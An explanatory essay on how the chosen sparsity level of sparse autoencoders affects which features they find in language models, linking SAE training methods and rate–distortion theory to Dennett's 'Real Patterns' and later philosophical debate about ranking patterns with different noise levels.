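# Are the features that sparse autoencoders find at different sparsity levels equally real patterns?

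## What does one choose when one chooses how sparse a sparse autoencoder should be?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large set, and researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. They must choose how few directions to allow at a time and how much error to accept in return. Different choices produce different sets, and nobody has settled whether one set describes the larger network better than the rest.

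### Activations, features and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation, and the next layer computes its own activations from these. An activation of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. Interpreting activations one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call a unit like this polysemantic, and a unit that responds to just one thing monosemantic.

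The linear representation hypothesis offers a different unit. It holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions for whatever is present, each multiplied by a strength. Such a concept or variable in the network is called a "feature". In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the activation at the token "Canada" might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The superposition hypothesis adds that a network has many more features than dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d exactly perpendicular directions, but far more nearly perpendicular ones. As long as few features are present at once, they interfere with each other only a little.

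Neither hypothesis is established. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version of the linear hypothesis (all concepts are best represented linearly) from a weak one (some are). They find support for the weak version and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one. They also point out that polysemantic neurons don't establish superposition, since neurons can be polysemantic even when there are enough for each feature to have its own. This uncertainty matters because an SAE returns a list of directions whether or not the network fits the hypotheses.

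### What an SAE computes

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths f(x), and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation x̂:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The SAE learns the matrices W and the fixed offsets b. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Each entry of f(x) belongs to one latent, which is a unit of the SAE together with its direction, a column of W_dec. The directions together form the dictionary, and their number is the SAE's width. A latent is something the SAE learned, while a feature is something in the network that the latent is supposed to track. The distinction matters because how well latents match features is in dispute.

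Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over a large body of text:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. S is a penalty that grows as more latents become active or as their activations get larger, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token; a lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

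### A small example

Suppose the activation is (3, 1, 0) and the SAE's dictionary contains the three axes. With no latent active, the SAE outputs (0, 0, 0), and the squared error is 9 + 1 = 10. With only the first axis active, at strength 3, it outputs (3, 0, 0), and the error is 1. With the second axis also active, at strength 1, it reconstructs the activation exactly. If S counts the active latents, each one adds λ to the loss.

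| Active latents | Squared error | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The optimal code uses two latents at λ = 0.5 and one at λ = 2. The switch happens at λ = 1, where the second latent reduces the squared error by exactly as much as it adds to the sparsity penalty. Above λ = 9, the optimal code uses no latents. So λ sets how much squared error an additional active latent must remove to be included. When the latents' directions are perpendicular and have unit length, dropping a latent of strength a adds a² to the error and subtracts λ from the penalty, so the optimal code keeps a latent when a² is greater than λ.

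The activation (3, 1, 0) does not determine the exchange rate, λ. Someone who needs the second coordinate will set λ below 1, and someone who regards it as noise will set λ above 1.

### Four ways to set the sparsity

In practice trainers have used several penalties and rules, and they don't all have a visible λ.

The early SAEs, including those of Bricken and colleagues, penalised the L1 norm, which is the sum of the strengths. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number doesn't change when a strength changes slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. The L1 norm does provide a gradient, but it also makes the strengths too small. In the example above, an L1 penalty with λ = 1 keeps both latents active but yields strengths of 2.5 and 0.5 instead of 3 and 1. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) lists this shrinkage as one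 flaw of the L1 penalty. Another is that an SAE can lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by making every strength smaller and every direction longer, so trainers have to hold the directions at unit length.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) applied TopK to language models. TopK drops the penalty, and the trainer sets L0 directly by choosing k. The encoder keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the others to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error plus, in practice, a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing.

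BatchTopK keeps the same average number of latents per token but chooses them across a batch. Suppose a second token has the activation (3, 2, 2). TopK with k = 2 rebuilds the first token, (3, 1, 0), exactly but drops one of the 2s from the second, for a total error of 4. BatchTopK keeps the four largest activations across both tokens, which are the two 3s and the two 2s. It drops only the 1, for a total error of 1 at the same L0. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the number of active latents under this rule ranged from one to more than 80 per token.

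JumpReLU, the method of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gives each latent its own threshold. It sets strengths below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged, which avoids the shrinkage. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents. This count still has no usable gradient on a single token, but its average over many tokens does, and the method estimates that gradient. Slightly raising a latent's threshold switches it off on a few tokens where it was barely active, which increases the average error and reduces L0. Training pushes each threshold towards the point where the added error equals λ times the reduction in L0, which is the calculation from the small example carried out over a whole corpus.

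A fixed budget of active latents also implies a trade-off between error and sparsity. In the two-token example, TopK kept a latent that removed 1 unit of error on the first token and left out one that would have removed 4 on the second. *Priors in Time* (2025) expresses this with Lagrange multipliers, which are the penalties per active latent that a fixed budget implies. TopK has a separate multiplier for each token, and BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. Bussmann and colleagues started from a chosen L0 and had to search for the λ that would bring a JumpReLU SAE to it. On GPT-2 Small, they used λ values of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 for L0 values of 16, 32 and 64. On Gemma 2 2B, an L0 of 16 took a λ of 0.02, five times as high. The same λ may therefore produce different sparsity on different networks, which is probably one reason why people prefer to quote L0.

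Current SAE releases offer a choice of sparsity levels. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, offers most of its SAEs at L0 values of 50 and 100. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models at target L0 values from 10 to 150, and one of the model cards, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, labels the choices "small", "medium" and "large". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso disagree with most of the literature, which they say treats L0 as a neutral design choice.

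### Width, and how to read a frontier plot

The choice of sparsity interacts with the choice of width. If the example's dictionary had a fourth direction, along (3, 1, 0), a single latent could rebuild the activation with no error, where the narrower dictionary needed two. The new direction might be a feature of the network or just a combination that happened to occur, and we can't tell which from the error or L0. In the extreme case, Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct perfectly by giving every possible activation its own latent, while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

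SAE widths vary greatly in practice. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer model, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs have between about 16,000 and about a million latents.

Researchers usually compare SAEs by holding the width fixed, training at several sparsity levels and plotting each SAE's L0 on the horizontal axis and its reconstruction error on the vertical. The curve of the lowest error reachable at each L0 is the sparsity–reconstruction frontier, and an SAE's position on or near that curve is its operating point. For the activation (3, 1, 0) with the three axes, the frontier consists of the points (0, 10), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The first latent reduces the error by 9 and the second by 1, and λ selects the point at which adding another latent would reduce the error by less than λ.

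If one training method's curve lies below another's, that method does better at every L0, at least by the measure plotted. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used such plots to argue that JumpReLU matches or beats TopK. Two dots on the same curve can't be ranked this way, because each is better on one axis and worse on the other. Gao and colleagues fitted a joint formula for error as a function of width and k, and no value of k stands out in the fit. This is only weak evidence against a special k, because a formula this smooth could hardly have shown a corner even if there were one.

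The choice of vertical axis also matters. Many plots show the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation. This can be misleading when one direction carries nearly all the variance. In Delisle and Tan (2026), *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% unexplained outside that direction. Other plots replace the activation with its reconstruction and measure how much worse the language model's predictions get. Sparsity can do more damage by one measure than by the other. In He, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, raising L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained but generally preserved the model's performance better. McDougall and colleagues say the field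 has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

### Bits and the rate–distortion curve

The tradeoff between latents and error is a version of an older problem in compression, and much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from the theory of that problem.

A bit is the answer to one yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. When the answers aren't equally likely, a good code can do better on average. For an event with probability p, the average cost is the entropy

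H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(0.5) is 1 bit, while H(0.01) is about 0.08, because an event that almost never happens takes little to report.

"Latent number 512 is active on this token" is a yes/no event of this kind. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50, and the latents fire independently and equally often, which is the case that needs the most bits. Then p = 50/16,384, and a message listing the active latents takes about 490 bits per token. At an L0 of 100 it takes about 879 bits, somewhat less than double. If the L0 stays at 50 but the dictionary widens to 1,048,576 latents, the message takes about 790 bits. Encoding the strengths takes extra bits in every case. L0 is a rough proxy for the length of the message, and it doesn't account for the dictionary's width.

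Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked how short a message can be if the receiver tolerates some error. The length of the message is its rate, and the error it leaves is the distortion. His rate–distortion function is

R(D) = the minimum of I(x; x̂) over all codes whose average distortion is at most D,

where the mutual information I(x; x̂) is the number of bits that the copy x̂ carries about the original x. For a long run of fair coin flips, a perfect copy needs 1 bit per flip. A copy that may get a fraction D of the flips wrong needs 1 − H(D) bits, so accepting errors on 11% of the flips cuts the message in half.

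*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) applies this picture directly to SAEs. A sender and a receiver agree on an SAE in advance, and the sender then transmits only the active latents and their strengths. L0 is the rate and squared error is the distortion. The rate excludes the dictionary because both sides already have it, and this choice makes wide dictionaries look more efficient than they might otherwise.

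Every point on the curve R(D) has an optimal code, meaning that no other code uses fewer bits at that level of error. The theory gives no reason to prefer one D to another. This isn't a problem for an engineer who compresses photographs, because theّ size of the screen or the speed of the connection will determine the choice, and nobody asks which file size shows the true parts of the picture.

People who train SAEs ask a similar question: if two operating points on the frontier yield different features, is one set more real than the other? The question hardly comes up in the small example, because the sparse code is the fuller one with a term left out, and both use the same axes. But a trained SAE learns its dictionary along with its code, and learns it afresh at each sparsity level, so an SAE with an L0 of 10 may use different directions from one with an L0 of 100, not just ninety fewer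 latents per token. Bricken and colleagues asked early on whether networks are in some basic sense composed of features or whether features are a "convenient post-hoc description", and they left the question open. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1991 that two patterns can be equally real even if they treat different amounts of the same data as noise. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that in networks whose features they built by hand, some sparsity levels produce latents that are wrong.

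## What does Dennett mean by saying that two patterns with different noise levels can be equally real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked whether beliefs exist. People predict one another very successfully by attributing beliefs and desires, but a belief isn't obviously a thing in the head, as a blood vessel is. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which physicists have good reason to take seriously even though they are mathematical points and not pieces of matter. He also defined a point that nobody has reason to take seriously, the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. He thought a belief is real in the way that a pattern in data is real, and he used very simple data to explain what he meant.

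### Six frames and a test

Dennett's example uses six frames, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row as alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, which makes five black bars, a pattern Dennett called "bar code". The program also got some of the dots wrong at random. Bedau and Humphreys (2008), in *Emergence*, an anthology that includes the paper, give the noise ratios as 25% for A, 10% for B, 25% for C, 1% for D, 33% for E and 50% for F. The bars in D are almost perfect, and F looks like pure noise. Dennett took a pattern to be something that could in principle be recognised, so he resisted saying that F contains a hidden bar code, even though the same program made all six frames.

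To make that precise, he imagined sending a frame to someone else. The sender can always use the bit map, which gives the colour of every dot in turn and takes 900 bits. The frame has a pattern if some shorter message would let the receiver rebuild the frame exactly. Dennett took this idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description of it is much shorter than the series itself. By this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

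For these frames, the shorter message states the rule and then lists the exceptions. Listing an exception by its position among the 900 dots takes about 9.8 bits. The list for D, which has about nine exceptions, takes about 88 bits, but the list for A, which has 225, would take about 2,200, far more than the 900 bits needed to send the frame dot by dot. Dennett said only that the message should be "suitably encoded", and a good code does much better than a list of positions. If each dot is wrong with probability p, such a code takes about H(p) bits per dot to record the exceptions, where H is the entropy, or 900·H(p) for the frame.

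| Frame | Noise | Wrong dots, on average | Bits for the exceptions | Bits left for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| A, C | 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

Frame F fails because even the shortest statement of the rule makes the message longer than the bit map. Whether E passes depends on how briefly the sender can state the rule. "Ten rows of ninety: ten black followed by ten white", typed at eight bits a character, takes about 400 bits, which is too many for A, C or E to pass. A code designed for striped pictures might need only a few dozen bits.

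So the test depends partly on what the sender and receiver have agreed in advance. In a footnote, Dennett considered the extreme case, where they have agreed on the names A to F and the sender can transmit any of the frames in three bits. He replied that a system of names has to cover every possible 900-dot frame, and in such a system the names are as long as the bit maps. He also described a frame as a window on a much larger world of data, which helps with the milder cases because the sender states the rule only once, however many dots follow. At 33% noise, bar code saves about 0.085 bits per dot, so the savings offset even the 400 or so bits of the typed-out rule after about 4,800 dots, a little over five frames.

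Dennett notes in another footnote that his program took its random errors from a pseudo-random number generator. The generator is itself a short program, and a receiver who had it could reproduce its output exactly. F therefore probably has a short description, and if it does, it contains a real pattern by Dennett's definition, although a viewer couldn't find it. Dennett didn't draw this conclusion, but it implies that what counts as noise under one rule may follow another rule exactly.

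A pattern can be real even if nobody notices it. If the 900 bits of frame B were written as hexadecimal digits, four bits per digit, they would look random to a human reader. The bars would still be there, and a creature with different senses or interests might find them easily.

### Three attitudes to the noise

Dennett pointed out that people want different things from a description. Someone who needs every detail of frame A will describe it as bar code with exceptions at dots 7, 8, 11 and so on. Someone who cares how noisy the frame is, but not where the noise falls, will call it bar code with 25% noise, and frames A and C will count as the same pattern. Someone who wants to ignore the noise will call it bar code, while a copy-editor will go further and remove the noise.

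The exact description takes about 730 bits beyond the rule, while stating only the noise ratio takes a few. If the receiver then draws perfect bars, 225 dots will differ from frame A on average. If the receiver adds 25% random noise of their own, about 338 will differ. The noisy copy looks more like A even though fewer of its dots match. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a collection of Dennett's essays, similarly notes that reproducing the statistics of a noisy source is a bit easier than reproducing one particular signal, because "to model coin tossing, toss a coin".

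The bit-map test uses exact descriptions. "Bar code" is a short message, but the receiver can't rebuild frame A from it alone, so the sender has to count the 730 bits for the exceptions when testing whether the pattern is real. Once the pattern has passed the test, people may leave the exceptions out of their descriptions without making it any less real.

### Jones and Brown bet on the next dot

In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown look at the same series of dots. Jones sees one pattern with n% noise and Brown sees another with m% noise, and each bets on the next dot. Each knows roughly how often his pattern fails and chooses his odds accordingly. Dennett says that if both patterns are real, both men will get rich, and there may be no ground for calling one of them right and the other wrong.

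Dennett then gives the two patterns different noise levels. Jones uses the bar code pattern as it appears in frame E, which is easy to calculate but wrong about a third of the time. Brown has found a further pattern in some of the errors that Jones accepts as random. Brown's rule is much more complicated, but it is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown tells Jones that his "noise" is actually pattern, and that Jones's own pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that this is a matter of taste. Brown has to work hard for each prediction, while Jones can predict quickly and place more bets, and Jones says he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion.

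*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) shows that a gambler who receives noisy tips about fair bets can make money grow exponentially, at a maximum rate equal to the rate at which the tips convey information. With even odds on each dot and a rule that is wrong with probability p, this maximum is 1 − H(p) doublings per bet. At this rate, Jones's money doubles about every twelve bets, and Brown's about every 1.4. Over 900 dots, Jones's money doubles 77 times, and bar code saves 77 bits on frame E before subtracting the bits needed to state the rule. Both numbers equal 900 × (1 − H(p)), so each bit saved, before that subtraction, corresponds to one doubling of the gambler's money.

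Jones's reply therefore depends heavily on how fast he can bet. Brown earns far more per bet, so Jones keeps up only if he places more than eight bets for each of Brown's. Dennett allowed for this by supposing that Jones places more bets than Brown can.

The choice is between a compact description with a lot of noise and a longer one with less. Dennett thought the answer depends on how quickly someone can recognise the simple pattern, how dangerous mistakes are and how much effort they can spare. Evolution has usually settled this already. He borrowed an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects while an anteater averages over an area full of ants. Scientists make the same choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for everyday calculations.

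McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, describes a case with several noise levels. An ellipsoid fits the height of the sea with large errors. Adding the hills and valleys that uneven gravity creates in the sea's surface reduces the errors, and adding local tides and currents reduces them further.

### Two interpretations of Ella

Later in the paper, Jones and Brown each attribute a set of beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella, and the two sets agree in general shape but not on every point. Dennett had in mind W. V. Quine's thesis that two schemes for translating someone's speech might both work and yet differ, with no fact about which is correct. The philosopher Donald Davidson considered this harmless, since 32° Fahrenheit and 0° Celsius are also two descriptions of one temperature. Dennett thought the analogy was flawed because Ella's interpreters can make different predictions.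 In his example, Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not.

Over time, Jones and Brown sometimes agree and are right, and sometimes agree and are wrong, in which case both blame noise. When they disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and there may be no regularity in who is right that would help either man correct his account. Suppose Ella kills herself, as Brown predicted. Brown was right about something terribly important, but he may have been wrong on other occasions, such as whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett argued that Jones is no less principled in treating the suicide as noise than Brown was in treating the dinner order as noise.

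Dennett accepted that the evidence would come to favour Brown in the last seconds before Ella's death, and perhaps earlier for someone who studied her in enough detail. But this person would be studying the physical processes in Ella and no longer interpreting her beliefs. Jones and Brown had both ignored that detail so that they could make practical predictions. Dennett still thought that some interpretations are better than others. If an interpreter protects his account by claiming that Ella took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and then invents something else to explain that, he is wrong about her.

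Dennett concluded that there could be "two different, but equally real, patterns discernible in the noisy world". Jones and Brown wouldn't agree on which events are pattern and which are noise, and "nothing deeper would settle the issue". In a footnote he recalled a similar case in which two people agree exactly on what a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and therefore about which of its actions are mistakes. He thought the question of which program it is really running has no answer.

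Suppose Jones and Brown each make the same 100 yes-or-no predictions about Ella. They agree and are right on 70, agree and are wrong on 10, and disagree on 20, with each right on 10 of those. Each is therefore right 80 times. A third person who bets only when they agree will be right on 70 of 80 bets, and at even odds this person's money can double about 37 times, compared with 28 for Jones or Brown alone. So even if there is no regularity in who is right when they disagree, both men could do better by listening to each other. But the third person has no view about Ella on the 20 disputed points, so can't say whose interpretation is correct.

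### Refinement and conflict

The bet on the dots and the interpretation of Ella support different conclusions. In the bet on the dots, Brown's pattern refines Jones's, since Brown can accept the bar code pattern and add a rule for many of its exceptions. Given their error rates of 5% and 33%, Brown must be right in at least 87% of the cases where they disagree. We can call both patterns real and still say that Brown knows more about the series. Whether the extra knowledge is worth the extra work remains an open question.

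The interpretations of Ella *conflict*. Neither man can reach the other's account by adding detail to his own, and when they disagree, neither is consistently right. Their accounts may have the same amount of noise, as in the numerical example, where both are wrong 20% of the time, but the men differ about which events are noise. Dennett used the words "equally real" only for this case, although people could easily apply them to the dots as well.

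Dennett held both kinds of pattern to the same standard. Each must allow a description shorter than the bit map and help someone win bets. Astrology fails, he wrote, because people have got rich by selling its patterns but never by betting on them. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) similarly interprets Dennett as requiring regularities that persist in new data from the same source, so a quirk of one sample doesn't count. Dennett left everything beyond this standard to the observer's purposes. In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) likewise argues that how well a description compresses the data is a mathematical fact, while the user's goals and limits determine how much detail to lose, how accurate to be and how much computation to use. Other philosophers have since tried to tighten the standard.

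### Fodor's demand for a clean process

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are more than a pattern useful for prediction. As Dennett (1988) summarised his view in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, they are real states with definite contents, and they cause things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor also held that thinking is a chain of mental events that carry representations. If he is right, the pattern that people see in one another's behaviour is a noisy version of an exact pattern in the brain, and the noise comes from slips and errors of observation. Frames A to F fit this description, because Dennett's program drew exact bars and then added the noise.

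Dennett answered with a second set of frames. For the top one, he scattered black dots around columns 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 according to normal distributions, so the dots thin out gradually and the bars have no edges. He then placed a narrow window, three dots high, at random positions on the frame. Each time, all three dots in the window took the majority colour. After many repetitions, bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, though no step in the process contained a sharp bar. A careful observer could still tell the two sets apart, because the edges in the second set often fall at column 9 or 11 instead of exactly at 10. Dennett argued that even someone who knows which process made a frame may reasonably go on describing it as bar code.

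This shows that a sharp pattern can come from a process without sharp parts. It doesn't show that people's beliefs arise this way. Dennett said Fodor's view might be true, but objected that it went far beyond the evidence. In the 1988 review he had even recommended trying Fodor's view first, because biologists had learned a great deal by treating genes as simple units before they found out how inaccurate this was.

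Dennett's conclusion about Ella also depends on Fodor being wrong. He called the indeterminacy a stable possibility if no clean inner process explains why the pattern is visible. If Ella's brain did contain a definite list of beliefs, one interpreter could be closer to that list than the other. Similarly, frame A has a correct noise ratio of 25% because the program set it.

Interpretability researchers have a version of this dispute. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, who worked on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, criticised the view that everything a network represents is a direction with a single meaning, so that a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the whole computation. He called this view the strong feature hypothesis and, in a later comment, "SAE realism". He drew on another of Dennett's distinctions, between explicit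 and tacit representation. A chess program may always move its knights correctly without the rule for knights being written anywhere in it, because many small mechanisms together produce legal moves. Smith accepted that networks represent many things explicitly, but doubted that they represent everything this way.

*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies Dennett's idea to grammar in people and language models. It argues that linguistic competence shouldn't require a circuit that implements a function exactly and without loss, because by that standard neither brains nor large networks would have it.

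### Frames, rules, noise and bets in an SAE

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, treat each input to a machine-learning model as one of Dennett's frames. For an SAE, the natural frame is the set of activations a network produces at one layer while reading a body of text. The bit map is a list of every number in every activation, to some fixed precision. The dictionary and the active latents with their strengths take the place of the rule. The noise is the residual, which is the activation minus the SAE's reconstruction.

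The match is loose in several ways. Bar code is one short rule for the whole frame, whereas an SAE needs a large dictionary and a new list of active latents for every token. A dot is either right or wrong, but a residual has a size and a direction, and the number of bits needed to encode it depends on the precision the receiver needs.

L0 isn't a noise level either. Smith imagined a network that represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents could describe each object with two of them, one for its colour and one for its shape. An SAE with nine latents could use one for each combination, such as "red circle". Both could reconstruct the activations perfectly, leaving no noise, even though L0 would be 2 for the first SAE and 1 for the second. If all nine combinations are equally common, an ideal code needs about 3.2 bits per object for either SAE.

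According to *Methodological disaster zone*, an SAE's features are not uniquely determined even when its sparsity is fixed and its reconstruction error is zero. So two SAEs could conflict even if their noise levels were the same, like Ella's interpreters, who have equal error rates.

The bet is the hardest part to apply to SAEs, because Jones predicts a dot he hasn't seen, while an SAE's encoder receives the very activation it has to rebuild. A low reconstruction error on new text shows that the dictionary works beyond the training data, but not that the latents help anyone predict what the network will do next. A closer equivalent would be using the latents to forecast the network's output, or changing a latent's strength and forecasting the effect. Dennett would probably have accepted the second test as a bet, since he wrote in a footnote that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern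 has also found a causal power, which experimenters can test by manipulating variables.

Dennett's view of two SAEs would depend on how their latents are related. Suppose the SAE with the higher L0 keeps the directions of the sparser one and adds others that account for part of its residual. The two are then like Jones and Brown betting on dots, and a researcher can choose between them by weighing the extra latents against the smaller residual. If the SAEs instead split the same activations along different directions, and neither set extends the other, they are more like the two interpretations of Ella. Dennett's claim that no deeper fact settles which is right would then apply only if the network has no definite set of features of its own.

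## Have later philosophers found a way to rank patterns with different noise levels?

Dennett set a minimum standard for a real pattern and left the choice among patterns that meet it to the observer's purposes. Later philosophers have proposed stricter standards, and one has argued that no standard works. Jones and Brown's bets on the dots provide a common test for these proposals. Suppose the two men have ten frames, with 9,000 dots in total. Jones's rule takes 40 bits to state and is wrong 33% of the time. Brown's rule includes Jones's, takes 2,000 bits to state and is wrong 5% of the time.

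| Message | Bits for the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 40 | 8,234 | 8,274 |
| Brown | 2,000 | 2,578 | 4,578 |
| Bit map | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

Both messages are shorter than the bit map, so both patterns are real by Dennett's test. To rank them, a philosopher would need a reason to call one more real than the other.

### McAllister's case that every pattern is real

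McAllister defines a pattern as anything one can subtract from the data. He writes a data set as E(x) = A(x) + R(x), where A is the pattern and R is the remainder. A can be any function, because R makes up the difference. The dots therefore contain Jones's pattern, Brown's pattern and a pattern of polka dots, each with its own remainder.

Scientists often find several patterns in one data set. One of McAllister's examples is an index of photosynthesis in evergreen conifers. Botanists attribute its daily cycle to pigments that convert into one another, its cycle of a few days to changes in the water held by the leaves, and its seasonal cycle to the changing ratio of chlorophyll to other pigments. Researchers can also find evidence in what others treat as noise. Astronomers studying starlight ignored the lines that ozone in the earth's atmosphere left in their records, and Elizabeth Griffin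 later used those lines to study how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century.

According to McAllister, researchers' interests determine which pattern they study. They look for a certain mathematical form, such as a straight line, and accept a certain amount of noise. He thinks these are good reasons to study a pattern but not to consider it more real than the others. He argues that a criterion of reality must not assume what the world contains and must not depend on anyone's decisions. A rule that only patterns with less than 10% noise are real would fail the second requirement.

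McAllister then rejects both of Dennett's criteria. If a pattern has 5% noise in one data set and 20% in the next, he would say we should revise our estimate of the noise, but have learned nothing about whether the pattern is real. He rejects compression as a criterion because the bits a pattern saves depend on what else is in the data. If we keep the cause of a real pattern but change all the other causes, a bogus pattern may compress the new data better than the real one.

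Neither objection does much to weaken Dennett's minimum standard. A rule that is wrong about half the dots doesn't compress the data or help anyone win bets, and that threshold isn't a convention. If new causes make the supposedly bogus pattern compress the data well, they have produced that pattern, so it is no longer bogus in that data set. But McAllister's point holds above the minimum. Error rates of 33% and 5% are both better than chance, and the dots don't determine how much better a pattern has to be.

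His own view is that every pattern is evidence of something, because the world causes all of the data and must therefore cause every component of it. This doesn't follow, because data can be divided into components that match nothing in the world. A reading of 7 is the sum of 3 and 4, but it is also the sum of 1,000 and −993, and whatever caused the reading needn't have contained anything that contributed 1,000. Applied to SAEs, this view would make a dictionary of random directions as real as a trained one, since the residual always makes up the difference. It would count SAEs at different sparsity levels as equally real only because it counts every pattern as real.

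### Data and phenomena

McAllister had earlier criticised the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward, who in 1988 distinguished data from phenomena. Data are individual measurements, including their accidental details, while phenomena are the stable features of the world that scientific theories explain. Patterns in the data are evidence for phenomena. Bogen and Woodward thought there are far fewer phenomena than patterns, and McAllister objected that they had no coherent way to tell which patterns are evidence of a phenomenon.

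Their distinction suggests the reply that researchers don't have to decide this from the data alone. In McAllister's example of the height of the sea, oceanographers attribute the difference of about 20 kilometres between the equator and the poles to the earth's rotation. They attribute a difference of about 150 metres between Iceland and Sri Lanka to uneven gravity, and one of about 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal to causes such as tides, currents and wind. They can study each cause separately. The three patterns have very different noise levels, but they are evidence of different phenomena and don't compete.

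McAllister would answer that this breaks his first requirement, because it relies on beliefs about what the world contains. The disagreement is about whether that requirement is reasonable. It makes sense for someone who wants to work out what exists from data alone. Scientists are rarely in that position, and people who train SAEs aren't, because they can experiment on the network as well as study its recorded activations.

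We can use the distinction to rank Jones and Brown only once we know how the dots arose. If one process draws the bars and a second disturbs them in a regular way, Jones has found evidence of the first process and Brown has found evidence of both. If a single process produces all the dots, Jones has described it approximately and Brown has described it more accurately.

### Millhouse on compression and interpretation

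Dennett inferred the reality of patterns from their compressibility by treating a high-level model, such as a list of someone's beliefs, as a compressed version of the system's detailed behaviour. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, Millhouse (2022) argues that data science practice complicates this interpretation and undermines the usual justification for real patterns.

A model can be much simpler than the data without compressing them. Suppose exactly 450 of the 900 dots in a frame are black. That description is short, true and useful to anyone betting on the total. Knowing it shortens the list of dots by about 5 bits, but stating the number takes up to 10, so it saves nothing overall. Similarly, Gładziejewski describes pressure as a way of compressing information about the molecules in a gas, but nobody can work out where the molecules are from a pressure reading. Before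 we can say that a simple model compresses something, we have to decide which data it must recover and how precisely.

An SAE latent may therefore help predict what the network will do without saving many bits in the description of the network's activations, or the reverse, so success at one task is not automatically evidence of success at the other.

Millhouse has proposed another criterion, based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. An interpretation translates states of the system into states of the model, and if a short program can do this translation faithfully, the system has the pattern to a high degree. For a calculator chip, the program might treat voltages above a certain level as 1 and lower voltages as 0. Someone could also interpret a rock as a calculator by pairing each arrangement of its molecules with a step in a calculation, but the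 program would need a table with an entry for every moment.

This criterion excludes contrived patterns and allows degrees of reality, but the degrees don't correspond to noise levels. A program that reads the chip's voltages to the nearest volt is about as long as one that reads them to the nearest thousandth of a volt. The criterion can rank Jones's and Brown's patterns only after someone chooses how much error the interpretation may contain. If the program must account for every dot, it has to include the exceptions, and Brown's pattern needs a shorter program (4,578 bits) than Jones's (8,274 bits). If it may ignore the exceptions, Jones's pattern needs only 40 bits and Brown's needs 2,000.

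### Does the fine pattern make the coarse one dispensable?

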